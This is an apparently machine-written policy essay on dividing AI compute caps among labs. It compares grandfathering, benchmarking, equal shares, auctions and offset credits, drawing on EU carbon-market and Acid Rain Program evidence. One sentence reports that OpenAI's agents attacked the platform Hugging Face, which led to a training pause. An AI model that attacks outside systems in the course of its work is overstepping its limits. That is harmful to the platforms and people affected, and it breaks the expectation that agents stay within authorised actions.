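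Tying each side's limit to the other's use is attractive for a treaty because neither side has to accept the other's account of a past year. But it works well only if both sides start with similar use. Suppose two countries each promise to use no more than 90% of the compute the other used the year before. If both start at 100 units, their limits fall by 10% a year. If one starts at 100 and the other at 60, the larger user has to cut to 54 in the first year, while the smaller may grow to 90.

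## Dividing the baseline among early movers, fast growers and newcomers

Companies within one country can differ as much as countries do. Once a regulator fixes an industry total, any compute one company gains has to come from another, so each company will support the rule that gives it the largest share, given its history. Suppose again that the total for Labs A, B and C is 623 units, 30% below the 890 they used in 2026. Lab A is the early mover, Lab B the fast grower and Lab C the newcomer.

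### Four ways to divide 623 units

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, write grandfathering, or allocation by past use, as

A = γ × H,

where A is the company's allowance, H is its use in the reference period and γ (gamma) is a scaling factor. If H is use in 2026, γ is 0.7. If H is use in 2025, when the three labs together used 380, γ has to be 623 ÷ 380 = 1.64. Bornstein and Bedi assume that γ is below 1, but in an industry that grows this fast, an old base year can require a higher figure even when the aim is a cut.

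Benchmarking uses output instead of past use:

A = O × B × C.

Here O is the company's output, B is the benchmark (the amount of use the regulator allows per unit of output) and C is an assistance factor that raises or lowers the result. B and C don't refer to Labs B and C. Suppose output means answers of a standard quality, and Labs A, B and C produce 130, 180 and 30 units of it. Lab A uses 2 units of compute per unit of output, and the other two use 3. If the regulator sets the benchmark at Lab A's 2, the allowances total 680, and the regulator needs an assistance factor of 0.916 to reduce them to 623.

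Equal shares ignore both history and output. An auction allocates nothing in advance, and each lab buys what it wants at the going price.

| Rule | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual use in 2026 | 260 | 540 | 90 |
| Grandfathering by 2026 use | 182 | 378 | 63 |
| Grandfathering by 2025 use | 328 | 295 | 0 |
| Benchmarking | 238 | 330 | 55 |
| Equal shares | 208 | 208 | 208 |

Bornstein and Bedi consider equal shares unfair. They argue that a company like OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would have to turn some of them away if it received the same share as a small firm such as Harvey AI. OpenAI would have to turn users away only if companies can't trade their shares. With trade, Lab C could sell its spare 118 units to Lab B, and equal shares would mainly move money from large companies to small ones.

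At an invented price of $5,000 per H100-equivalent-year, the total of 623,000 would be worth $3.1 billion. Grandfathering by 2026 use would give Lab B $1.9 billion of that, and equal shares would give it about $1 billion. An auction would give all of it to the public. Carbon Market Watch (2026), a campaign group, objects on these grounds to free allowances in the European Union's carbon market, which it counts as revenue that governments could have spent on climate action and vulnerable people. Schwartz also prefers auctions, because they prevent windfalls and let newcomers buy in on the same terms as everyone else.

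The main argument for free allowances is that companies would otherwise leave. Bornstein and Bedi expect that AI companies would relocate if they had to pay for allowances. They call this "AI leakage", after the carbon leakage that European free allowances are meant to prevent. They offer it as a conjecture and give no evidence that AI companies would do this. A company could serve many of its customers from data centres abroad, but it would still need allowances for that compute if the regulator counted its compute in every country. Free allowances would discourage a move only if the company lost them by leaving.

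### What restraint costs an early mover

If Lab A had used the 400 units it planned for 2026, a 30% cut would have left it with 280. Because it used only 260, the same cut leaves it with 182. Its restraint therefore lowers its permitted use by 98 units in every year that the limit lasts, in addition to the 140 units it gave up in 2026.

The loss is smaller if the total stays at 623 whatever Lab A does, but the units Lab A loses then go to its rivals. If Lab A had used 400, the labs' combined use would have been 1,030 and Lab A's share of the total would have been 242. By holding back, it loses 60 units, of which Lab B gains 51 and Lab C gains 9. With a fixed total, a company that slows down for the sake of safety before a reference period ends loses part of its allocation to companies that didn't.

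AI companies could already be lowering their future baselines by slowing down. OpenAI paused some training and slowed its wider development work after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. If a later law used 2026 as its base year and the chips stood idle in the meantime, both companies would have lowered their own baselines. If the law used 2027 instead, moving the work into January could raise Anthropic's baseline.

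Lab B is in the opposite position, because its share of the industry's compute rises every year. Of a total of 623, it would receive 234 with a 2024 base year, 295 with 2025 and 378 with 2026. It doesn't have to do anything dishonest to gain from this. It only has to ask for another round of consultation, and a reasonable case for more study will usually exist. (A company can also expand on purpose to raise its baseline, which is a separate problem.)

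A newcomer's allowance depends entirely on the baseline rule. Under a 2025 base, Lab C gets no allowance and must buy all 90 units it uses from its two competitors. Under a 2026 base, it gets 63 units, the same 30% cut as the other labs. That cut probably hurts Lab C more, because a lab in its first year already has many of its fixed costs but few of its customers.

### Targets that follow recent performance

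The problem with resetting a baseline each year on recent figures has been known for decades. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise whose planners use its current performance to set its future targets. The enterprise weighs the reward for better results now against the harder target they bring later. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, points to studies of Soviet planning from the 1950s onwards. If a factory met its target, planners raised the next one, so the manager had less reason to try hard.

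For compute, good performance means using less. Suppose each year's limit is 70% of the previous year's use. A lab that uses one unit less this year loses 0.7 units of its limit next year, 0.49 the year after, and so on. The total loss is 0.7 ÷ (1 − 0.7) ≈ 2.3 units, provided the lab would have used its full limit in every later year.

Experiments suggest that competition can weaken the ratchet effect. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) had participants play firms and workers, and firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. They found a substantial ratchet effect without competition, but it nearly disappeared with competition, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. This is less reassuring for AI because competing for customers doesn't give labs a choice of regulators. A worker can leave an employer who raises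 the target, but an American lab has only one federal regulator.

Trade changes the problem without removing it. If each unit used this year earns γ free units next year, and a company values next year's money at a fraction δ (delta) of this year's, a permit with price p really costs it

p × (1 − δ × γ).

With γ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, a permit at $100 costs the company only $37 if the price stays the same from year to year. Schwartz's argument that companies behave the same whether they buy their allowances or receive them free fails here, because it assumes that the free allowance doesn't depend on what the company does next.

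The total can still hold when allocations are continually updated. In *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, Böhringer and Lange studied how companies respond when they foresee that today's decisions will affect tomorrow's allocation. *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, reports that they showed continual updating can produce the best possible outcome in a closed market with a fixed number of firms. The price rises until it offsets the discount. In the example, it has to be 2.7 times as high, so that 37% of it equals the old price. The Norwegian paper then lets firms enter and leave, and finds that their incentives to do so are the same as under a fixed base year. The free allowances are also worth the same in total to existing firms, because the higher price makes up for the shorter time they receive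 them.

These theoretical results hold only if the total is fixed and every company in the market faces the same discount. If a lab can buy permits from another scheme whose price it cannot affect, the price doesn't rise and the lab uses too much. If the regulator gives each lab its own limit and forbids trade, there is no price to correct for the discount, and the 2.3-unit penalty applies in full.

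### Early-action credits

The regulator could offset Lab A's penalty by counting the compute it chose not to use. If Lab A's 2026 use is treated as 400, Lab A gets 242 of the 623 units, Lab B gets 327 and Lab C gets 54. Lab A then has the share it would have had without its restraint, and Labs B and C have smaller shares as a result. They can object that the 400 was only a plan, which Lab A might have missed anyway for lack of chips or customers.

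Germany's first allocation plan for the EU carbon market spared plants the general cut if their owners had completed a large enough modernisation between 1994 and 2002. The country's budget of allowances was fixed, so special treatment for some plants meant deeper cuts for others. Germany had several such special rules, and when total claims exceeded the budget, officials had to reduce the remaining plants' allowances again.

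An AI regulator could avoid much of the argument about early movers by registering voluntary cuts as they happen. A lab that intends to pause would file its plan and its chip-hour records in advance, and an auditor would confirm how many chips stood idle or moved to other work. Little money would be wasted if no law followed. Without such a register, a lab that paused in 2026 will have to reconstruct how much it cut later, when it has a financial stake in the answer.

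Counting from 2025 would also protect Lab A, but it would give the lab 328 units when 242 would be enough to undo its penalty. Lab B could fairly call the extra 86 units a windfall for having been large early on.

### Reserves for newcomers

Schwartz suggests setting aside some allowances for companies with no history. He gives an example from American airports, where airlines hold a limited number of landing slots. When Delta and US Airways wanted to swap slots in 2011, the Federal Aviation Administration approved the deal on condition that some of the slots were auctioned to small and new carriers.

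In AI, a reserve for newcomers has to be large to be much use. Under the 2025 base, a reserve of 10% of the total takes 33 units from Lab A and 29 from Lab B and gives Lab C 62, about what it would have had under the 2026 base. Training a current frontier model takes about 10²⁷ operations, or about 80 units at 40% of full speed. The reserve would therefore cover most of one training run and leave nothing for serving customers or for a fourth lab that opened in 2027. A European official who sets aside a few percent for new steel plants has a much easier problem, because steel plants don't triple in size each year.

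The European rules for new plants also show a drawback of being generous to newcomers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1842* (2019), a new plant's free allowances for each of its first two years rise with its activity that year. That is reasonable for a factory with customers waiting, but an AI lab under the same rule would have a strong reason to expand as fast as it could.

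Incumbents may also try to claim the reserve. Lab B could move its research into a subsidiary and present it as a newcomer while keeping its own history. The European regulation requires each yearly report to include the structure of the plant's corporate group. An AI rule would need at least that, because a lab can set up a new company much faster than a manufacturer can build a plant.

### How Europe sets product benchmarks

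The EU has tried to divide allowances by efficiency instead of history. Under its consolidated allocation rules (EUR-Lex, 2024), a plant's allocation is its median annual production over the reference period, multiplied by a benchmark for the product and a factor for the risk that production will move abroad. The allocation still depends on the plant's past production, but a plant that polluted more to make the same amount of steel gets no extra allowances.

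*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) sets the benchmarks for 2026–30. For each of 54 products and processes, the European Commission found the average emissions of the most efficient 10% of plants in 2021 and 2022. It compared that average with the benchmark's starting value from 2007–08, calculated the yearly rate of improvement and extended it to 2027–28. The total reduction over the 20 years must be between 6% and 50%.

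The benchmark for grey cement clinker, the main ingredient of cement, started at 0.766 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker. The best plants averaged 0.689 in 2021–22, which is 10% lower after 14 years. At the same rate, the fall over 20 years is 14.4%, so the new benchmark is 0.656. Even the best plants will therefore emit slightly more than the benchmark unless they keep improving. For heat, whose benchmark applies to products without their own, the best plants averaged 7.2 tonnes per terajoule. But the 50% limit meant that the heat benchmark could fall only from 62.3 to 31.2, which is more than four times what the best plants emit.

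This method would adjust too slowly for AI. The EU will use data from 2021–22 to set allowances until 2030, and the Commission didn't adopt the benchmarks until June 2026, after extensive checks and corrections. If the compute needed for an answer of a given quality falls to a third each year, a benchmark based on four-year-old data is 81 times too generous. The EU's maximum benchmark reduction of 50% in 20 years would also be far too small.

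The ratchet effect also depends on the number of companies. When many plants share a benchmark, no single plant can affect it much by improving, so the effect is weak. Among three labs, the most efficient 10% is one lab. If that is Lab A, each improvement it makes lowers its own future allowance, so it may prefer to hide or delay improvements.

Research compute is even harder to benchmark, because research has no standard output that a regulator could count the way it can count customers' questions. Europe has the same difficulty with some emissions from chemical processes, so it uses grandfathering for them. A plant receives allowances for 97% of its median past emissions until 2027 and 91% from 2028, which is A = γ × H with γ = 0.97 and then 0.91. A benchmark might therefore work for the compute that serves customers, but research compute would still need a historical figure, an equal share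 or an auction.

Benchmarks don't end the lobbying either. Refindustry's *EU updates ETS free-allocation benchmarks for 2026-2030* reports that the new values would cut free allowances by more than 16% on average in 2026, and that the heat and fuel benchmarks each fell by 34%. Makuch (2026), in *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions*, reports that member states approved the new values only after the Commission promised to review its method and give industry more free allowances. According to the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), the Commission's follow-up proposal would raise the heat and fuel benchmarks and hand out about 80 million more allowances. The dispute is now about ratios instead of base years, and ratios are probably harder for outsiders to follow.

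### Growth, closures and mergers

A fixed allocation becomes unfair when companies change size, so the EU adjusts it. Each year the authorities compare a plant's average activity over the last two years with its historical level. If the difference is more than 15%, they change its allowances by that percentage. Ignoring smaller changes saves paperwork and lets a plant cut back a little without losing allowances. An AI lab that grows threefold in a year would pass the 15% threshold within about seven weeks, so the threshold would give it no stability. Its allocation would follow its growth a year or two late.

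If a plant closes, its allowances fall to zero from the following year. Without that rule, Lab A could shut down under the 2025 base and go on selling 328 units a year. But the rule may also lead an owner to keep a poor facility running just to keep the allowances. Zoettl finds that most economic work on free allocation looks at how much firms produce and emit but neglects how updating affects their decisions to build, upgrade or retire facilities. Those decisions would be especially important in AI, where companies replace chips every few years and would have a reason to keep old hardware switched on if allowances were tied to it.

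The European rules have a separate article on mergers and splits, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/331, Article 25* (2023). The simplest principle for AI would be that a merger or split leaves the combined allowance unchanged. Grandfathering satisfies this principle if the compute history moves with the chips and no one counts it twice, but equal shares do not. If Lab B split into two companies, each of the four labs would receive 156 units, so Lab B's two halves would have 312 between them instead of 208. If Labs A and C merged, their combined share would fall from 415 to 312. An equal-share rule would therefore need a strict definition of a company, with all affiliates counted together.

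### The AI Cap-and-Trade proposal

Bornstein and Bedi's paper, published in January 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to write an allocation rule for AI. Unlike the pacing proposals, it aims to make AI use less energy and to enable small companies and academics to compete with firms that can spend billions on chips. Its example of success is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that responded to American export controls by finding cheaper ways to train and run its models.

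The scheme covers only inference for customers. Bornstein and Bedi fear that capping all compute would harm research, and they note that inference brings in most of the revenue and produces a large part of the emissions. They conservatively estimate that OpenAI, at 2.5 billion prompts a day, uses about 10²⁷ operations a year on inference, about as much as one frontier training run. The scheme would exempt the compute that matters most to a government that wants to slow capability research.

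Companies above a certain number of FLOP would receive free "AI Allowances", measured in units of power such as megawatts. They could sell or save what they didn't use, and would pay a heavy penalty for exceeding what they held. The regulator would calculate each allocation as A = O × B × C. Output, O, is the number of FLOP the company uses. The benchmark, B, is the power needed per FLOP. The assistance factor, C, could reward clean energy or penalise past violations and monopolistic behaviour. If a company's own power use per FLOP is E, its allowances let it perform

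F = A ÷ E

operations. A company that needs less power than the benchmark can perform more operations than its output figure, or sell the difference.

Two theorems support the claim that this reduces computation. In both, a company uses x FLOP a year. Its models' error falls as x rises, in proportion to x⁻ᵏ, where k is a positive number. Each FLOP costs a. Without any scheme, the company maximises

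u = −x⁻ᵏ − a × x.

It stops adding compute when the benefit of one more FLOP, k × x⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, has fallen to its cost, a. The first theorem solves this for x:

x* = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1)).

Under cap-and-trade, the company can also sell y FLOP at a price b, or buy them, in which case y is negative. It now maximises −x⁻ᵏ − a × x + b × y, and x + y may not exceed F. Since it can sell every FLOP it doesn't use, each one it does use costs a + b. The second theorem is therefore

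x* = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1)), with y* = F − x*.

Because b is positive, the second x* is always smaller than the first. With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, use falls from 10 to 7.1, a cut of 29%. F doesn't appear in the formula for x*, so it affects how much the company buys or sells but not how much it uses.

Bornstein and Bedi also show that a company can end up better off than without the scheme if its allocation is large enough. In the same example, F must be at least 8.3, which is less than the 10 the company would otherwise have used. But every unit sold is bought by another company, so sales and purchases cancel out overall, and each company ends up with an amount of compute it wouldn't have chosen freely. Their combined utility therefore falls, and some companies can gain only if others lose more. The formula leaves out the benefit of lower emissions, which may justify this loss.

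The second theorem also takes the price b as given, but in a real market b depends on how many allowances the regulator hands out. If companies together receive more allowances than they want to use, the price falls to zero and the second theorem becomes the same as the first.

### When the allocation follows use

A larger gap between the proof and the proposal is that the proof treats F as fixed, while the allocation rule makes it depend on the FLOP a company uses. Bornstein and Bedi don't combine the proof with the rule, so what follows is an inference from their formulas.

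If output means this year's use, O equals x, and F = x × B × C ÷ E. The company can then sell y = x × (B × C ÷ E − 1). Putting this into its utility and asking again where one more FLOP stops paying gives

k × x⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = a + b × (1 − B × C ÷ E).

For a company exactly at the benchmark, E = B, so if C is 1, the bracket is zero and the condition is the same as without the scheme. Each extra FLOP uses one permit and earns one, so the company has no reason to cut. A company more efficient than the benchmark earns more permits than it uses, so it profits from computing more. If it is efficient enough that B × C ÷ E reaches 1 + a ÷ b, the model has no upper limit on use.

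The EU's two-year average, which Bornstein and Bedi mention as an example, would weaken this effect. A FLOP used now would raise the allocation by half a FLOP in each of the next two years. If companies value each later year at 90% of the one before, and prices don't change, these future permits are worth 85.5% as much as the same number received today. The table again uses k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, so use without a scheme is 10.

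| Company's power per FLOP | Fixed allocation | Allocation follows current use | Allocation follows two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% above the benchmark | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| At the benchmark | 7.1 | 10 | 9.3 |
| 20% below the benchmark | 7.1 | 11.5 | 10.4 |

With the lag, a company at the benchmark cuts its use by 7% instead of 29%. A more efficient company still expands slightly.

A declining benchmark helps if it falls faster than companies improve. If the regulator lowers B by 20% and a company's efficiency stays the same, a company at the benchmark moves up to the first row of the table. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall naturally as companies become more efficient, and total FLOP to fall with it. But if E falls as fast as B, the ratio between them doesn't change and neither does the number of operations. Energy use per operation would still fall, which is a gain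 for the climate.

The most reliable solution is to fix the total number of permits. In the EU, the Commission adds up the preliminary allocations and, if they exceed the limit, scales them all down by a common factor. The number of permits then can't grow when everyone uses more, and the price rises until companies keep to the total, as in the closed market that Böhringer and Lange studied. The AI proposal as written has no such factor, so despite its name it could work more like a subsidy for efficient chips than a cap.

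Counting FLOP as output creates a separate problem. If a lab finds an algorithm that answers the same questions with half the operations, its output under the rule halves, and so does its next allocation. The EU met this problem with its heat and fuel benchmarks, which also measure an input. If a plant's activity falls by more than 15% and the operator can show that better energy efficiency, not lower production, was the cause, the plant keeps its allowances. If activity rises and the operator can't show that production rose too, the authority may refuse an increase. The test compares heat or fuel used per unit of product. An AI regulator could do the same for inference, but it would need a unit of product after all, such as the standard answers in the earlier example.

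### Disputes between leaders and followers

Each lab can present its preferred rule as fair. Lab A will argue that it invested early and then showed restraint. Lab B serves the most customers now, and a rule that ignores them would interrupt services people have paid for. Lab C will object that a historical baseline rewards the companies that caused the concern. Schwartz sees some merit in protecting past investments, partly because it makes an industry less hostile to regulation, but he doesn't think these benefits outweigh the windfall and the barrier to newcomers.

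A fair division can be based on who should benefit from a public resource, rather than on history or efficiency. New Zealand gives 40% of its fishing shares to the Maori for this reason, and a government could likewise reserve compute for universities or hospitals. It would also help to describe allowances as temporary licences rather than property. A compute limit would almost certainly need later reductions, and Schwartz warns that holders who think they own their permits will fight any reduction or demand compensation.

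The gap is wider between countries. If both cut 30% from current use, the United States would keep its proportional lead over China. Chinese negotiators could reasonably object that this turns a temporary lead into a treaty right. Equal amounts per person would give China about four times the American total, and no American government would sign that. In the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants, countries compromised by giving late starters a later reference period. The baseline years are 2011–13 for richer countries, 2020–22 for most developing countries, and 2024–26 for a group that includes India. A country that is behind in AI could ask for the same, but the leader would give up much more by agreeing, because AI, unlike refrigerants, carries a military advantage.

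### The charge that limits protect incumbents

Some critics think the leading companies want regulation because it will keep others out. The newsletter AI Central takes this view of the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September. The signatories already have the internal controls in the accord, but smaller companies and developers of open models would have to build them from nothing if Congress later made them compulsory. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has likewise described the labs' safety campaign as a moat against competitors. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act costs a company up to nearly $35,000 a year, which is trivial for OpenAI but noticeable for a startup.

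The charge is strongest against grandfathering by 2025 use, because Lab C would have to get every permit from its competitors. That would be a far greater barrier to entry than any compliance cost. A size threshold would exempt the smallest firms but not a newcomer that wanted to compete at the frontier.

This criticism is much weaker against limits themselves. A cap on the largest companies restricts the firms that critics accuse of wanting one, and an equal-share rule would transfer money from them to Lab C. An auction removes the historical advantage, but a rich company could still outbid a poor one or buy permits to keep them from rivals, so the regulator would have to limit how many permits any one company may hold. Small companies can struggle in a permit market even without hoarding. When the United States let refineries trade the right to add lead to petrol, partly to help small refineries,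 small and new refineries faced higher transaction costs than the rest. Companies' motives are hard to prove, but the allocation rule is public, so anyone can check whether it favours the companies that proposed it.

### Antitrust risk when competitors set the figures

Companies could try to agree on baselines among themselves, especially while Congress fails to act. In the United States this would expose them to the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement without examining their effects. Holland & Knight list price fixing, market allocation and output restrictions among these, and think a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies this way. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

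How a court classifies a pacing agreement may decide the case. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow capability development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. The first looks like a restriction of output. By that standard, an agreement on baselines is about the riskiest form of pacing. A document that allots 182 units to Lab A, 378 to Lab B and 63 to Lab C looks like a cartel's table of production quotas, whatever its purpose. The labs would also have to share their compute records and growth plans to draw it up, and exchanging such information is itself a common ground for antitrust complaints.

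Existing antitrust exemptions help only a little. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, but only partially, according to Holland & Knight. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver. Companies can avoid the antitrust problem by acting alone, as Anthropic did when it invited in outside evaluators, but a lab that cuts its compute alone faces the early-mover penalty. Companies can also jointly ask Congress for a binding limit, since American law generally protects joint petitions to the government.

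A waiver that let the labs coordinate would need to be narrow. If Congress also let them set the figures, Labs A and B could agree on 2025 as the base year, give reasons that sounded responsible, and leave Lab C with no allocation. It would be safer for companies to submit their records in confidence to a public body, which would choose the reference period and the allocation rule. The waiver would then cover only the companies' compliance with those decisions.

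## Deciding when a reduction deserves credit

A credit rewards the gap between what a company did, which chip-hour records can show, and what it would have done without the scheme, which nobody can observe. Lab A would earn 140 credits for using 260 units in 2026 if its abandoned plan to use 400 were the baseline, but the plan doesn't prove that it would have used 400.

Before crediting a reduction, regulators have to consider whether the seller would have made it without payment. If so, the credit lets the buyer use more compute without any extra cut to offset it, and total use rises. Regulators therefore require additionality, meaning that the reduction would not have happened without the credit. A plain limit doesn't need this test, because a regulator can order a 30% cut from 2025 use without asking what anyone would otherwise have done.

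### From a claimed cut to a number of credits

The Kyoto Protocol set up the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) so that projects in developing countries could sell carbon credits to richer countries. Many later programmes follow a similar procedure. An AI regulator could use the same steps, though most would be harder to apply to AI.

The regulator starts by defining the activity that the credit covers. A lab that pauses one training programme might claim credits for that programme, for all its training or for all its compute use. A claim for the one programme is the easiest to measure, but it misses chips that the lab moves to another job. The regulator then estimates the business-as-usual path, ideally from chip deliveries, power contracts and past growth as well as the lab's own plans.

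CDM reviewers test for additionality by asking whether the law already requires the project, whether it would make money without credits, whether some other obstacle would have stopped it, and whether similar companies already do the same thing. A lab that slows down because its chips arrived late would fail such a test. The regulator also sets a crediting period, after which the baseline expires. Most CDM projects could choose either ten years or seven years with two renewals. Forecasts of AI compute go wrong much faster than forecasts for those projects, so a period longer than a year would be hard to justify.

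Two deductions remain, one for activity that has moved elsewhere and one for uncertainty:

credits = (B − M − L) × (1 − d).

B is the business-as-usual estimate, M is measured use, L is the activity that moved outside the boundary, and d is the uncertainty discount. Suppose a reviewer finds that Lab A's chip contracts would have supported only 330 units in 2026 and that an outside firm did 15 units of work for it, and applies a 20% discount to the estimate. Lab A then earns (330 − 260 − 15) × 0.8 = 44 credits instead of 140. Another reviewer might estimate that the contracts would have supported 360 units, which would earn Lab A 68 credits, without either reviewer having made an obvious mistake.

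### Why the wrong companies volunteer

Even an estimate that is right on average leads to false credits if companies can choose whether to join. Suppose three smaller labs, D, E and F, look alike to the regulator, which gives each a baseline of 100. Without the scheme, Lab D would use 70, Lab E 100 and Lab F 130. Each lab has a good idea of how much it would use.

If all three must take part, Lab D has 30 credits to sell and Lab F has to buy 30. The errors cancel, and the labs use 300 units in total, as the regulator expected. If entry is voluntary, Lab F stays out, because joining would only cost it money. Lab D joins and earns 30 credits without changing anything. When a company with a binding limit buys those credits and uses 30 more units, total compute rises by 30.

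Economists call this adverse selection. It also keeps out labs that could make real cuts. Lab F might be able to cut 20 units more cheaply than any other lab, but it would still use 110, which is above its baseline, so it would earn no credit.

### Power plants that joined the Acid Rain Program

The United States ran a large test of voluntary entry in the 1990s. From 1995, its Acid Rain Program required the 263 dirtiest large generating units to hold a tradable allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Other units didn't have to comply until 2000 but could join early, normally only if they shared an owner or operator with one of the 263. A unit that joined received free allowances based on its past emissions. Montero (1999), in *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, identified 620 units that could have joined, and 182 of them did.

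| Sulphur dioxide (thousand tons) | 1985 | 1990 | 1993 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182 units that joined | 1,377 | 1,272 | 973 | 853 |
| 438 units that stayed out | 2,104 | 2,386 | 2,505 | 2,884 |

The units that joined the programme voluntarily had been cutting emissions for years, while the others had been increasing them. Most of the cuts at the units that joined came before the government could have approved any application, so the programme can't have caused them. They happened mainly because railways had lowered their charges for carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming.

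The volunteers received 1,329,000 allowances for 1995 and emitted 853,000 tons, an apparent reduction of 476,000 tons. To estimate how much of this was real, Montero compared the change in their emission rates after 1993 with the change at other units, adjusting for factors such as distance from the Wyoming coalfields and state pollution limits. He estimated that the volunteers would have emitted about 1,079,000 tons if they had stayed out. The real cut was therefore about 226,000 tons, with a 95% range of 74,000 to 378,000, and the volunteers received about 250,000 allowances for reductions they did not make.

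After environmental groups complained, the government tried to prevent this by basing each unit's allowances on the lowest of four past or permitted emission rates, instead of the lower of two. Even so, surplus allowances strongly affected who joined. In one of Montero's models, an average coal-fired unit had a 32% chance of joining. The chance rose to 84% for a unit whose surplus was one standard deviation above the mean, and to 70% for a unit whose emission rate was equally far above the mean, a sign that it could cut emissions cheaply.

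Some of the volunteers made cheap cuts, which saved money for companies that would otherwise have made expensive ones. Montero weighed these savings against the harm from extra emissions, valued at $300 a ton, and found a net loss of about $2 million. The 95% range runs from a loss of $25 million to a gain of $21 million, so the provision may have done some good. With the Environmental Protection Agency's much higher estimate of the harm, the loss would be several hundred million dollars. Montero doesn't reject voluntary entry, because the spread of Wyoming coal had surprised almost everyone. But an AI regulator should expect such surprises all the time, because chip supply, algorithms and demand can change a lab's path within months.

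### Wind farms, stoves and forests

Carbon offsetting, where every seller is a volunteer, has produced similar results. In *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) searched more than 1,000 wind farms in India for those that received CDM credits despite appearing more profitable than competing farms built without them. If investors were willing to build the less profitable farms without credits, they would very likely have built the more profitable ones without credits too. At least 52% of the approved offsets went to such farms. The true share could be higher, because the method counts only the clear cases.

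The database covers 1,346 wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, 476 of them in the CDM, according to Mirova's summary of the research, *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*. LSE, where some of the researchers worked, calculated that the CDM might have added 6.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if the same rate held throughout the programme. That is a large assumption, because the CDM also paid for dams, landfill gas projects and the destruction of industrial gases.

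Probst and colleagues (2024) covered more kinds of project, reviewing 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects and 51 studies of similar work that earned no credits. They estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. The figure was 11% for cleaner cooking stoves, 25% for avoided deforestation and 68% for the destruction of HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture (though some plants raised their output to earn more credits). Wind power and improved forest management showed no statistically significant reduction. The credited projects accounted for about a fifth of all credits issued and were ones that researchers had been able to study, so the average for the whole market could differ.

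Forest projects have caused the most argument, because their baseline is a forecast of how many trees people would have cut down. West and colleagues (2023) compared 26 projects in six countries with combinations of similar unprotected areas. They found that most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and that only about 6% of the credits 18 of them were expected to generate by 2020 matched a real reduction. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) had matched small plots inside 40 projects with similar plots outside, and found 47% less deforestation inside over the first five years. Both findings can be true, because a project can halve deforestation where there was little to begin with and still sell far too many credits if its baseline was set as if loggers were about to clear the forest.

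Defenders of the projects dispute the comparisons. Verra, which runs the largest voluntary carbon registry, replied that matched areas can't capture the local pressures on a particular forest. Mitchard and colleagues (2023) argued that West's team had used unsuitable satellite data and poorly chosen comparison areas. These are reasonable grounds for doubting the figure for any single project, but they are a weaker explanation for why studies of wind farms, stoves and forests, using different methods, have all found that too many credits were issued.

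All these studies also depended on dozens or hundreds of similar projects to compare. Only a handful of companies lead AI development, and they watch and copy each other, so a pause at one may change what the rest do. If an AI credit scheme issued too many credits, researchers might never be able to show it.

### Standard baselines and deliberately low ones

Carbon programmes have responded by no longer letting the seller make the estimate. In 2023 Verra adopted a method in which it sets deforestation baselines for whole regions and divides them among projects according to local risk. The Paris Agreement's rules for the CDM's successor require baselines below business as usual. In 2024 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality standards, refused its label to credits issued under the existing renewable-energy methods because their additionality tests were too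 weak.

A standard baseline stops each seller from writing its own forecast, but sellers can still choose whether to join. California's offset programme used regional averages of forest carbon as its baseline. Badgley and colleagues (2022) found that projects tended to be in places where forests naturally hold more carbon than the average, and that about 29% of the credits they examined were excessive.

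The same thing would happen with labs. The combined compute of Labs A, B and C grew by a factor of 2.34 between 2025 and 2026. If the regulator applied that factor to each lab's 2025 use, Lab A's baseline would be 468 and it would earn 208 credits, 68 more than it would earn even with its own abandoned plan as the baseline. Lab B's baseline would be 422, below its actual use of 540, so it would stay out.

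Setting the baseline low reduces false credits, but it also discourages real cuts. Suppose Labs D, E and F have paths of 70, 100 and 130, and each could cut 20 units if paid. Each unit cut would cost the lab a quarter of the credit price. The last column assumes that companies with binding limits buy and use all the credits.

| Baseline for each lab | Credits issued | Real cuts | Change in total compute |
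|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 40 | +30 |
| 90 | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| 80 | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| 70 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline of 90, Lab E still makes its cut and the scheme issues 20 fewer false credits. At 80, Lab E would earn nothing for cutting, so it leaves the scheme. Total compute falls only at a baseline of 60, where Lab D cuts 20 units and receives 10 credits. This improves on the original scheme, but the gain is small for the amount of administration required, and the regulator could find the right baseline only if it already knew the labs' paths.

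A flat discount has a similar weakness. By Montero's figures, 47% of the apparent reduction was real, so the regulator could issue 47 credits for every 100 claimed. Using the average from Probst and colleagues, it would issue fewer than 16. But a lab that made a costly cut would get the same reduced payment as a lab that did nothing. Labs with real cuts would be the first to leave, and the remaining claims would need an even larger discount.

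### OpenAI's two pauses

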